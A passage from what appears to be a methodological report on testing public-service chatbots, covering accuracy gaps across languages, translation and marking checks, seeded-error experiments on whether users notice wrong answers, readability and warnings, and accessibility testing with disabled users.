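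The models did badly in both languages, and an agency would be unlikely to choose them. Knowles and colleagues report that large commercial models answered an improved set of questions far better, but that the gap between the two languages seemed to persist.

A badly written question distorts the results less in this design than in an ordinary benchmark. An ambiguous question lowers the score in both languages, so the difference between the scores stays roughly the same.

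### Election questions in English and Spanish

A larger study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, tested six general consumer chatbots, not government systems. The researchers asked each chatbot 20 questions about voting in each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports on the 2,400 replies, all collected in June 2026 with web search switched on. For each state, 15 questions were ordinary, such as whether people can vote by mail, and five were leading questions about election controversies, often built on false or misleading claims.

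The researchers used official sources to write a reference answer, including deadlines and exceptions, for each ordinary question. A language model flagged possible mistakes in the replies, and seven analysts then sorted them into categories.

| Category | Meaning | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, specific and clear | Right, and complete for the question | 71% | 55% |
| Ambiguous, hedging or incomplete | The main point is right, but a voter who relied on it could miss a deadline or lose their vote | 16% | About 27% |
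| Outdated or inaccurate | Old rules given as current, or a false statement | 12% | 18% |

The gap in complete answers between English and Spanish is 16 points, although the figure is 14 in one passage of the report. Either figure is well outside the margin of error, which is about 4 points with 900 replies per language. Most of the gap came from omissions. Spanish replies were at least as long as English ones but more often left out information, such as the option of a provisional ballot for a voter without the right identification.

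Every chatbot scored lower in Spanish than in English. GPT-5.5 dropped from 89% to 82%, and Meta's Muse Spark from 61% to 38%. GPT-5.5 in Spanish still did better than four of the other chatbots did in English, so an agency's choice of model can matter more than the language. But GPT-5.5 cost about 17.5 cents a reply, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 40% in Spanish, cost 1.7 cents. A service that handles 100,000 questions a month would pay about $17,500 for GPT-5.5 and $1,700 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

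The gap between English and Spanish almost disappeared on the leading questions, where the chatbots rejected the false claims in 91% of English replies and 89% of Spanish ones. A test made up of leading questions would have missed nearly all of the problem, which affected people who only wanted to know how to vote.

The results don't transfer directly to a government chatbot. The researchers chose states where rules had changed or were in dispute, and they asked each question only once. A government chatbot always searches official pages, whereas some of these replies cited nothing. Only a third of the replies without sources were complete, and among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. Searching may matter more in Spanish, or the chatbots may have skipped it on questions they would have got wrong anyway.

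### Translating the questions and marking the replies

A gap between languages can also come from the test itself. Government institutes from several countries ran a joint safety test in ten languages, and Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that literal translation was not enough. For instance, English names left in the translated questions produced a mixture of languages. The test was about harmful requests, but a question about housing benefit can go wrong in the same way. A stilted translation may confuse the chatbot more than a real message would. A careful translator can also make the question easier than the original. In the election study, the English question for Arizona uses official jargon, asking how to "cure" a provisional ballot, while the Spanish one asks how to correct the ballot so that officials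 process and count it.

The safer approach is to describe a situation to native speakers of each language, have them write the question in their own language, and then have a bilingual editor check that both versions contain the same facts.

Official terms are another difficulty because they can differ between countries that share a language. Koh (2026) reports in *New pilot trials AI translations of online govt resources* that the usual Malay word for "government", "kerajaan", suits a monarchy such as Malaysia, while Singapore, a republic, prefers "pemerintah". Singapore's new translation tool, Polyglot, therefore combines a language model with a database of approved terms. Benefit names are even harder to translate because other countries may have no similar benefit. The reference answer should list the acceptable translations and probably require the English name too, since the person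 will need it to recognise the form.

Markers who each see only one language may not be equally strict. Knowles and colleagues had three markers for English and five for French, and only one person marked both. Pairs of English markers agreed more often than pairs of French markers on whether a reply contained an error, with average scores of 0.80 and 0.65 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). If the French markers were also harsher, their marking caused part of the gap between the languages.

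To check whether markers had judged English and Spanish replies by the same standard, the election researchers reread side by side the 25 question pairs with the largest differences between the two languages, 300 replies in all. Rereading those pairs can reveal where markers were too hard on Spanish, but it probably won't reveal where they were too easy on it, so a random sample would have been a better check.

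### Asylum and health questions in four languages

Models have plenty of French and Spanish text to learn from, and results for other languages are worse. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes a test in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish Sorani, run with the research organisation Taraaz. Linguists compared replies from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small with the English replies to the same questions, on subjects such as asylum procedure, health care and school enrolment. All three models did worse outside English. The results were worst in Pashto and Kurdish, and some of the Kurdish text was nonsense.

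Readers can often tell when a reply is nonsense, but dangerous advice can be well written. One Farsi reply advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy, which could be dangerous. Another question came from an undocumented person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss, which can be signs of tuberculosis. Every non-English reply listed herbal remedies. In English, Gemini sometimes declined to list them and urged the person to get medical care.

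The test covers 120 questions and 655 evaluations, but it is a better measure of usefulness and tone than of accuracy. Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025) warns that the linguists did not always check the laws and organisations that replies mentioned. Respond Crisis Translation also has an interest in the outcome because it provides human translators. However, the embassy example doesn't depend on fine judgements.

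Marking replies in Pashto requires people who read it, so agencies will be tempted to use a language model instead. In this test, the linguists flagged worse tone or empathy in 241 cases, while the automated marker did so in 159. The linguists often chose "unsure" when rating fairness, but the automated marker never did.

*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a follow-up from Mozilla.ai, covers the same three models' answers to 30 asylum questions in English and Farsi. A fluent Farsi speaker scored Mistral Small's replies 4.10 out of 5 in English and 3.55 in Farsi. An automated checker called FlowJudge, using English rules, gave them 4.20 in English and 4.65 in Farsi. An agency that trusted FlowJudge would have concluded that Farsi speakers got the better service. Another checker, Glider, changed its score for the same reply by at least two points in 36% to 53% of cases when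 only the language of its rules was switched between English and Farsi. One person did all the human scoring, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) also concludes that developers must validate automated checkers separately for each language.

### Canada's tests of its own assistant

Canada tests its government-wide assistant, AI Answers, in both English and French. Early on, its French replies were wrong more often than its English ones, and it invented web addresses by translating English ones, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada.ca AI Answers wasn't built in a day* (2026). The team responded by translating French questions into English, having the model draft answers in English, and translating those answers into French. In the trial that ended in January 2026, experts and an automated marker put accuracy at 96.9% in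 English and 96.1% in French, Canada.ca reported.

Knowles and colleagues tried a similar approach with ordinary translation software, and it also narrowed the gap in their results. With translation, one of their models gave 6 more replies that were fully correct, but also 9 more that contained an error.

The Canadian trials used questions from real visitors, so French and English speakers asked different things. If the French questions were easier, the assistant could score the same in both languages despite being worse at answering in French. There is much less data for other languages. The second trial scored 94 answers in 22 languages, about four for each, and found a similar spread of scores to English and French. If the assistant had got all four answers in one language wrong, accuracy across the 94 answers would have dropped by only about 4 points.

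The team keeps English versions of these answers for evaluation, which helps experts who don't read Punjabi. But anyone who marks only the English version will miss errors introduced in the final translation, the text the user sees.

### Links to pages the user cannot read

French speakers who use AI Answers get a link to a French page. Someone who asks in Punjabi gets a reply in Punjabi, a link to an English page and a reminder to check the answer. To check it, they would have to read English, the language they were trying to avoid. They may notice almost none of the errors in a fluent reply.

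Users who can't read the cited page could run it through a browser's translation tool, which might expose a wrong date or amount. But if the tool and the chatbot mistranslate "household" in the same way, the translated page will seem to confirm the chatbot's reply. A link to an approved translation would be a much better safeguard. Where none exists, testers shouldn't count the citation as protection for these users.

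### Catching translation errors

The cheapest check is to translate the answer back. Software turns the Punjabi reply into English, and someone who reads English compares it with the original draft. If the Punjabi version had dropped "unless you have other income", the new English version would probably lack it too, and an official would see the difference. This helps agency staff much more than the user, who can't read either English version. It also can't find a mistake that was already in the draft. If the draft never mentioned rent, the two texts will match on that point.

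A quality score is a program's estimate of how faithful a translation is, made without a reference translation. A service could use it to hold back doubtful replies and offer a handoff instead. A high-scoring reply could still be inaccurate, since a perfect translation of a wrong rule would score well. The Farsi results are also a reason for caution, because automated scores may be least reliable in the languages where they are needed most. Before choosing a cut-off, testers would need human-rated translations in each language.

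Review by a qualified translator is the most dependable of these checks, but a translator cannot read every reply before it reaches the user. Translators can approve a list of official terms and the standard answers to common questions in advance, then mark a sample of live replies. They would have to mark 8,470 replies in total for a margin of 3 points in each of 22 languages, or about 3,060 for a margin of 5 points. The Canadian government already has translators evaluate the output of its internal translation tool, according to Slator's *Government of Canada Launches GCtranslate*.

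Singapore lets officers edit Polyglot's translations and asks the public to report errors. People will probably report clumsy grammar and misspelt words. They are less likely to report a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning, because those best able to notice the error can read the English page and have little need for the tool.

### Broken and mixed English

Many people with limited English will write to a chatbot in English anyway, and there is evidence that language models understand them. Teng (2026), in *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool*, interviewed seven migrant domestic workers in Singapore who had cared for older people, and watched them use the chatbot Sophia. Four said they could communicate well despite limited English, often in short fragments, and several were surprised by how much it understood. One said "it can reply a long long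 thing that is correct".

The study recorded how people felt about their conversations with Sophia, but nobody checked whether the replies were correct, and the researchers had told Sophia to decline medical, legal and financial questions. A chatbot that only partly understands someone can still give a suitable sympathetic reply, but it often can't give a suitable answer about benefits. "I work before, now no" might describe someone who lost a job last week or someone who left one two years ago, and the two may be entitled to different things. One participant also had trouble with the vocabulary in Sophia's replies, so even users whom the chatbot understood might not have understood its answers.

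More people will use a chatbot they find easy to talk to, which raises the number of questions in the harm formula whether or not the answers are right. Testers can measure accuracy by giving bilingual participants a situation and asking them to write the question twice, once in their own English and once in their first language. They can then mark both replies against the same reference answer to find out which language the agency should recommend, which may well differ for Spanish and Pashto speakers.

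## Experiments on whether people understand answers and notice errors

To measure how many errors users notice, researchers run seeded-error experiments, in which they mix answers they know to be wrong with correct ones and record what users do with each answer.

### Caseworkers and planted mistakes

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, ran such an experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who had about four years of experience on average. Caseworkers help people apply for SNAP and many other programmes but don't decide who qualifies. The researchers tested caseworkers instead of clients partly because trained staff can stop a wrong answer before it reaches a client.

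The questions are based on federal records of common mistakes in SNAP cases, such as unreported income or wrongly applied deductions. GPT-4 drafted the questions, auditors who check SNAP cases for two states revised them, and at least two experts verified each answer. The final set has 770 multiple-choice questions about California's rules, each with four or five options and a card describing the client. In 25 of them, the right answer changes with the details on the card. For example, a client over 60 can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but a younger client with no disability cannot.

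Each caseworker answered 45 questions between May and July 2025, without looking anything up. A control group of 31 saw only the question and the card. The other 94 also saw a suggestion that appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had collected the suggestions beforehand from two OpenAI models, using the instructions of a real caseworker chatbot built by the company Nava. For each question, experts picked the most helpful correct reply and, if the models had produced any wrong ones, the most plausible of those. By mixing the two, the researchers could set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels between 53% and 100%.

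| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Their average score |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| Low (53% to 73%) | 26 | 57% |
| Medium (80% to 93%) | 17 | 73% |
| High (96% to 100%) | 51 | 76% |

The control group scored 49%, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing, so the caseworkers knew some of the material but found the questions hard. All three kinds of chatbot raised the average score. To measure the effect of wrong suggestions, the researchers looked separately at the 35 questions for which they had a wrong suggestion to show. The last column below is calculated from their results.

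| Difficulty | Questions | Score with no suggestion | Score with a right suggestion | Score with a wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 20 | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All | 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% |

Break-even accuracy is how often the chatbot has to be right before its suggestions help more than they hurt:

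break-even accuracy = loss from a wrong suggestion / (gain from a right one + loss from a wrong one)

On easy questions, a right suggestion raised caseworkers' accuracy by about 10 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 45, so the chatbot had to be right 45 / (10 + 45) of the time, or roughly 82%, to break even. On hard questions, caseworkers already did so poorly that wrong suggestions could do little harm, and even a poor chatbot would have helped them. A mediocre chatbot might therefore do more damage on simple questions, which staff already answer well, than on hard ones. But a chatbot will usually be more accurate on simple questions, which reduces the danger.

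The result for easy questions comes from only four questions. The researchers also sorted the questions by how well the control group did on them, so a question could count as easy because a few people guessed it correctly. That would exaggerate the drop, although a 45-point drop is probably too large to be due to luck alone.

Caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion answered correctly 19% of the time, and in those cases they must have rejected it. Others may have rejected it and then picked a different wrong option, so the detection rate was at least 19% and perhaps much higher. The control group, which had no chatbot, got 62% of the same questions wrong. The harm formula counts every error that a user misses and acts on, but some of those users would have made a mistake anyway. Testers need a control group to separate those mistakes from the ones the chatbot caused.

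The caseworkers also had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between their estimates and its real accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not change noticeably with its quality. Years of experience made little difference to their scores. How often each person agreed seems to have depended mostly on habits they already had.

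The caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. Their scores levelled off as the chatbot improved, and even with one that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and think it is a bigger problem than following wrong suggestions. They are right about average scores, because a caseworker who copied every answer from the most accurate chatbots would have scored at least 96%. But caseworkers who don't copy make different mistakes from one another. If they all copied a chatbot that was wrong about some unusual circumstances, every client in those circumstances would get the same wrong answer.

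A real chatbot would probably help less than the best ones in the experiment. Nava's own chatbot scored 85% on the multiple-choice questions but 76% when the researchers asked 89 of them in open-ended form, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. The caseworkers also didn't have to type a question, so nobody could get a bad reply by leaving out a fact.

The experiment shows that trained staff struggle to detect plausible errors, but it did not include members of the public, who know fewer of the rules. They would probably catch fewer errors and also gain more from correct answers. But they know their own circumstances, have more at stake and may ask someone else. The result does weaken the idea that a human adviser is a reliable safeguard. If the adviser consults the same chatbot after a handoff, the client may well hear the same mistake from a person they have more reason to trust.

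Asking staff whether a tool helps is a poor substitute for this kind of trial. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a tool that drafts follow-up questions for the staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The staff rated it highly, and their results with it were much better than past records. But in a randomised trial on real past cases, staff with the tool did no better and worked no faster than colleagues without it. An agency that relied on a satisfaction survey or a comparison with past records would have concluded that the tool worked.

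### When people have to ask the question themselves

The caseworkers received a ready-made suggestion for a question someone else had written. Members of the public have to describe their own situation, and they can leave out information before the chatbot answers.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each person read one or two descriptions of a health problem, written as if it were their own. They then chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Doctors had agreed on the right answers. Three groups talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and the website of the National Health Service. The researchers also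 gave the full descriptions directly to the models. The control group's 47% in the table comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | About 43% |

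People who had a chatbot were worse at naming a condition than people who didn't, and no better at deciding what to do. Both groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it had the full description, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with people. Some users left out symptoms, and the model sometimes misunderstood. Fewer than 34.5% of users then put a relevant condition in their final answer, so in at least 31% of conversations the model named a relevant condition but the user did not.

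The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in only seven of those did the user add more later. The participants had a page listing every symptom, whereas a pensioner asking about a heating payment has to realise without help that their rent matters.

Choosing among the chatbot's suggestions was just as hard. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users' final lists were 38.7% correct, hardly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random. The advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

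Benchmarks would not have predicted these results. In several cases where people using the models scored below 20%, the models alone scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions.

Developers have replaced all three models since the 2024 experiment, but in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers says that studies of newer versions used for patient triage suggest the same problems. That seems plausible for the second loss, since even a better model depends on users to understand and act on what it writes. A chatbot that asked more questions could greatly reduce the first by drawing out details that users omit. Doctors rely heavily on asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the referral letter and the patient's account were enough to reach the eventually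 accepted diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases. The paper proposes marking a model on whether it asks the key questions first, which would suit benefits advice equally well.

The participants all spoke English and used an online research platform, so the experiment probably underestimates the difficulty for people with low literacy or limited English. They also weren't ill or frightened. A real patient might describe the symptoms more fully, or panic and leave out more.

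### Literacy and trust

Evidence is mixed on whether people who read less well trust chatbots more, partly because researchers measure different kinds of literacy.

*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, found that those who knew less about how language models work trusted ChatGPT more. However, people who know little about language models may still read very well. In a randomised trial of short lessons about asking ChatGPT health questions, *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, people with limited or marginal health literacy were less willing than others to use ChatGPT for low-risk questions. For higher-risk questions, health literacy made no clear difference. People who struggle with health information may therefore miss correct advice by avoiding ChatGPT, as well as follow wrong advice when they use it.

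Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge 15 pieces of chatbot advice, ten accurate and five inaccurate, about problems such as chest pain, a rash and a child's fever. They found no significant link between trust and how confident people felt about understanding health information. But only six participants said they weren't confident, too few to draw conclusions about people with low health literacy. Participants also rated their own literacy, and some people with poor comprehension may not know it.

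This study does give a detection rate, although the authors classified the advice themselves without asking a clinician. On average across the five inaccurate answers, 58% of people disagreed that the advice was accurate, 23% agreed and the rest were neutral. People also wrongly rejected the accurate answers 14% of the time. The detection rate means little without this false alarm rate, because a person who distrusted everything would detect every error.

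| Inaccurate advice | Wording | Rejected it | Accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | Confident | 77% | 11% |
| Child with high fever | Confident | 71% | 17% |
| Rash | Confident | 58% | 22% |
| Chest pain | Tentative | 42% | 27% |
| Headache with visual disturbance | Tentative | 42% | 36% |

People most often rejected the advice that heartburn is never dangerous, which was also the crudest of the five errors. The advice that a headache was probably caused by eye strain or dehydration misled the most people. The two tentative errors were harder to spot than any of the three confident ones. Five examples are too few to separate the effect of the wording from that of the subject, but a sensible-sounding "probably" may make a wrong answer more believable.

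The 58% is probably higher than the rate in ordinary use, because the survey asked people each time whether the advice was accurate, which would make anyone more wary. Gosciak's caseworkers, by contrast, were only trying to answer a question.

In an earlier experiment, people without medical training showed even less sign of noticing errors. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed 300 people answers from doctors and from a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. People rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and were about as ready to follow them. The low-accuracy group included answers that most of the physicians marked only as "maybe", so some may have been doubtful rather than wrong. The model is also several generations old, although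 a better model's errors are probably no easier to spot.

None of these experiments gives a reliable estimate of how often people who read with difficulty notice errors. *Health literacy and attitudes toward clinical AI*, a survey in Istanbul, recommends that future studies pair people's stated attitudes with records of what they do, such as the choices they make after using an AI tool. Agencies need both kinds of data on their own users, but they first have to establish whether people understood the answer.

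### Testing whether people understood

The cheapest check on comprehension is a readability formula, which estimates difficulty from the length of words and sentences. A widely used one is Flesch Reading Ease:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Higher scores mean easier text, and plain English usually scores 60 or more. GOV.UK Chat's reply to the pensioner began "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is 12 words and 15 syllables, for a score of about 89, which is very easy. Adding "unless your total taxable income is above the limit" makes it 21 words and 31 syllables and lowers the score to about 61. The version that could mislead the pensioner scores higher because the formula counts syllables and cannot detect a missing condition.

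Shekar and colleagues' results point the same way. The inaccurate answers had an average readability score of 30.4 and the accurate ones 20.8. The wrong answers were, if anything, slightly easier to read, though the difference was within chance. Yet researchers often use readability formulas alone. *Evaluating the readability, quality, and reliability of responses*, which scored three chatbots' answers about a form of arthritis, involved no human participants. Formulas are still useful for catching text that is clearly too hard. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, found that Nava's chatbot wrote at a US 10th to 12th grade level, above the recommended 8th. The policy manuals it drew on require college-level reading.

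Asking people whether they understood is not much better. Shekar's participants rated their understanding at 4.56 out of 5 for the inaccurate answers, 4.53 for the accurate ones and 4.32 for the doctors' answers. They probably did understand the inaccurate answers, but had no way of knowing they were wrong.

Teach-back is a health care method in which staff ask patients to explain instructions in their own words. Testers can do the same with a chatbot's reply and mark the explanation against the facts in the reference answer. For the winter fuel question, they might ask, "Your neighbour has the same pension as you and earns £3,000 a year from a part-time job. What would you tell them?" Someone who repeats "no, you keep it" has understood the chatbot's reply but missed what they needed to know. Testers should ask the question in conversation, because a written questionnaire would test the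 person's reading and writing again.

Task completion goes a step further and checks what the person would do. Bean and colleagues' two questions are a good model, because one records the decision and the other the reasons for it. Their scenarios also contained irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered, as they would in real life. A benefits version could work like this:

1. Several advisers write a situation and revise it until they agree on the right action, such as keeping the payment, setting money aside or phoning the agency.
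2. A second group of advisers, who haven't seen the agreed answer, checks that the situation leads to it.
3. A moderator describes the situation aloud. The participant then questions the chatbot in their own words.
4. The participant says what they would do and why.
5. Testers count mistakes that would cost the person money separately from those that would only waste time.

*AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) tried something close to the third step with people who had applied for SNAP. The researchers gave them a simulated rejection letter, asked what confused them, and let them ask a chatbot questions. The study was about trust, but testers could end the same kind of session by asking participants to make a decision and marking it right or wrong. The letter makes the session realistic, since many people turn to a chatbot because an official letter has confused them.

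A live chatbot may answer everything correctly during the test, so to measure whether participants notice errors, testers also need to plant some, of the same kinds and in the same proportions as the chatbot's own. Gosciak and colleagues used errors that models had made without being told to, but chose the most plausible ones, so typical errors may be easier to catch. At the end, testers have to tell participants which answers were wrong, or some will act on them.

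It is better to recruit more people than to show each person more errors. Because agreement is partly a habit, ten answers from one person carry less information than ten answers from ten people. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of answers by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of errors each person sees, and ρ measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). Suppose ρ is 0.2. If 40 people each see ten errors, the design effect is 2.8, so their 400 answers are equivalent to about 143 independent ones, and the margin of error on a detection rate of 50% is about 8 points. If 80 people each see five, the 400 answers are equivalent to about 222 independent ones, and the margin falls to under 7 points. Shorter sessions are also easier on people who find reading tiring. Even among Gosciak's caseworkers,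 who read as part of their job, more than a third failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions carefully.

### Warnings, links and confidence scores

A general warning that answers may be wrong could shift people from relying on answers too much to relying on them too little, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, if ten of 100 answers are wrong, a user who rejects 20% at random will, on average, reject two wrong answers and 18 right ones. If a warning makes the same user reject 40% at random, they will reject two more wrong answers but also 18 more right ones.

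Several studies suggest that general warnings work mostly by lowering trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that messages about the risks of AI in health reduced trust without making people more confident overall about when to rely on it. People who knew more about AI did become more confident, while those who knew less lost more trust and gained no confidence. In the trial of short lessons, average trust in ChatGPT was 3.17 in the control group, 2.84 among people who saw images and 2.58 among those who watched an animation. These results on trust don't show whether anyone became better at spotting wrong answers.

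Disclaimers had inconsistent effects in Denecke and Gabarron's survey. Between 50% and 89% of people said they would seek a second opinion after advice with a disclaimer, compared with 41% to about 88% after advice without one. The disclaimers varied in wording, and the advice differed in other ways, so the study is weak evidence on whether disclaimers make people seek a second opinion. People generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when it used tentative language.

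Links to sources help only if people open them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Every answer came with working links, and a button below the chatbot opened a web search. A browser extension recorded the pages people visited. Excluding AI tools, only 1% of those pages were ones the chatbot had linked to.

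The search button probably drew some people away from the links, and the questions were trivia worth ten pence each, so someone whose rent depends on the answer might look harder. But two thirds of these participants had a degree, so GOV.UK Chat's reminder to check the linked pages still looks like a weak safeguard for people who read slowly. These results don't show how well the reminder works for blind people using a screen reader.

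Checking the answers didn't reliably help, either. Some participants checked everything and others nothing, depending mostly on how they already felt about chatbots. Those who visited more ordinary web pages did not tend to score higher, but those who consulted another AI tool did. The researchers had chosen wrong answers that were common in search results, so searching often led people back to the same mistake. An official page linked from a government chatbot should be much more useful to anyone who reads it. People also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was friendly, opening with "Amazing question!" and using emojis, which an agency can easily avoid.

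Gosciak and colleagues did not test any of these remedies, but they point to earlier research on them. Citations can raise people's reported trust, and the team is now studying whether citations also make caseworkers more accurate. If citations raise trust but hardly anyone opens the links, undetected errors could become more common. The researchers are also wary of warnings, which may discourage people from following accurate suggestions.

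A confidence score is the chatbot's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers marked as 80% certain are correct. Gosciak and colleagues suggest trying calibrated scores but note that they may not improve accuracy when people and models make the same mistakes. Users also need to be comfortable with percentages to interpret the scores. A score would have done little to help the pensioner. The chatbot could correctly have given a very high score to the statement that a £33,000 pension is below the threshold, because the uncertainty was about income that nobody had mentioned.

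A warning specific to the answer, such as "This is only true if you have no other income," may work better than a general one. The pensioner then knows what to check, and the warning doesn't cast doubt on anything else. Denecke and Gabarron recommend warnings fitted to the symptom for similar reasons, though their survey didn't test this. An agency could test it by showing half the participants the general warning and half the specific one, then counting the wrong answers each group catches and the right ones it rejects.

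## Accessibility testing with disabled users

A warning beside a chatbot's answer helps a blind person only if their screen reader, a program that reads the screen aloud, reads it out. Some disabled people can't operate a chatbot at all, while others operate it easily but struggle to judge its answers. Testers should report ease of use and ease of judging answers separately, because a chatbot can do well on one and badly on the other. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026), which describes a question-answering tool for technical documents, also separates how helpful people find an answer from whether it is right and how easily they can check it. The tool shows the source of each answer, but its developers don't assume that opening the source is a practical check for a blind reader.

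### Testing the chat window

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). The guidelines require that people can perceive a page's content, operate its controls and understand both, and that the page's code works with tools such as screen readers. Each requirement has a level, from A (the minimum) to AAA. Accessibility laws that refer to WCAG usually require levels A and AA.

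Software can check some requirements by arithmetic. For text and its background, WCAG defines contrast as:

contrast = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

L1 is the brightness of the lighter colour and L2 is the brightness of the darker one, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Level AA requires a contrast of at least 4.5 for ordinary text. A common mid-grey on white scores 4.48 and fails, while a grey one shade darker passes.

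Checking other requirements takes a person using the chatbot. The table is based mainly on the *Self Assessment Checklist* in a playbook on accessible chatbots from MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation. "Focus" means the place on the page that responds to the keyboard.

| Feature | What the tester does | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Opens the chat, asks a question and picks an option without a mouse | The Tab key never reaches the chat, or can't leave it |
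| New messages | Asks a question with a screen reader running | The reply appears but the screen reader stays silent |
| Focus | Keeps typing while a reply arrives | The cursor jumps out of the text box |
| Zoom | Enlarges the page to 200% | The send button slides off the edge |
| Time limits | Leaves for ten minutes to find a letter | The chat has closed and lost the conversation |
| Speech | Dictates a question | One misheard word changes the meaning |

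Sighted testers easily overlook replies that a screen reader doesn't announce, because they can see the text arrive. Developers can prevent these silent replies by marking part of the page as a "live region", so that the screen reader announces anything that appears there. *Touching or Chatting* (2026), a study of how blind people learn to read charts, describes a chat window that the team tested and revised with a blind co-author. The screen reader announces "AI is thinking" and then reads out the reply. Each message has a heading, so the user can jump back through the conversation, and a label that only screen readers pick up, "You said" or "Assistant said".

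Many generative chatbots display a reply word by word. A screen reader may then read fragments, or start again each time the text grows. Testers should listen to whole replies through a screen reader and check that the last condition in a reply is as easy to hear as the first.

Older advice on keyboard focus may not suit a generative chatbot. MITRE's *Recommendation 4.3.4* is to move the focus to the newest message when the chatbot offers choices, so that the user can tab through them. That works for menus, but it interrupts a user who is typing a follow-up question.

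Time limits affect people who read slowly and anyone who has to look for a document. W3C's *Natural Language Interface Accessibility User Requirements*, which covers chatbots and voice systems, recommends extending the limit when the user asks or doesn't respond, according to Speech Technology's *Natural Language Interfaces That Everyone Can Use*.

*Patterns for accessible webchats* (2016), an early government example from the UK government's accessibility blog, demonstrates a chat with a human adviser using only a keyboard and a screen reader. The screen reader reads out the adviser's message and confirms that the user's own message was sent. The same tests apply when a chatbot hands a user to an adviser, since an accessible chatbot is little help if it passes people to a live chat they can't use.

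### Speech that software mishears

Spoken questions, which America.gov accepts, could help people who find typing hard. But speech recognition may work badly for people whose speech a stroke, cerebral palsy or deafness has affected. Developers usually measure it by word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

If someone says, "I can't work more than ten hours a week," and the software transcribes "can't" as "can", the word error rate is 11% (one word in nine), but the chatbot receives the opposite of what the person meant. Testers should therefore measure how many questions keep their meaning as well as the word error rate. MITRE's checklist requires only that speech errors be "infrequent" and that the chatbot recover gracefully, without giving a number.

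People who speak to a chatbot may not notice when it gets their words wrong. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) cites earlier research in which people without visual cues overlooked more than half of speech recognition errors. A chatbot could read the question back before answering, and testers could measure how many errors this helps people with atypical speech catch.

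### What software found in 106 chatbots

In *Multi-Tool Analysis of User Interface & Accessibility in Deployed Web-Based Chatbots* (2025), Rajmohan, Desai and Das checked public chatbots in health care, education, customer service and other fields. They collected 322 from directories, articles and web searches, and kept the 106 that still worked in a browser. They ran each through Google's Lighthouse and PageSpeed Insights and accessibility checkers from SiteImprove and Microsoft. Where the automated results were unclear, they tested by hand, for example by checking the order in which the Tab key moved through the page.

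More than 80% of the chatbots had at least one critical accessibility fault, such as an unlabelled button or a window that a keyboard user can't leave. The study also gives a figure of 45% for missing structure or misused labels in the code that screen readers rely on, but it is unclear whether this is a share of chatbots, as in the abstract, or a share of faults, as in the results.

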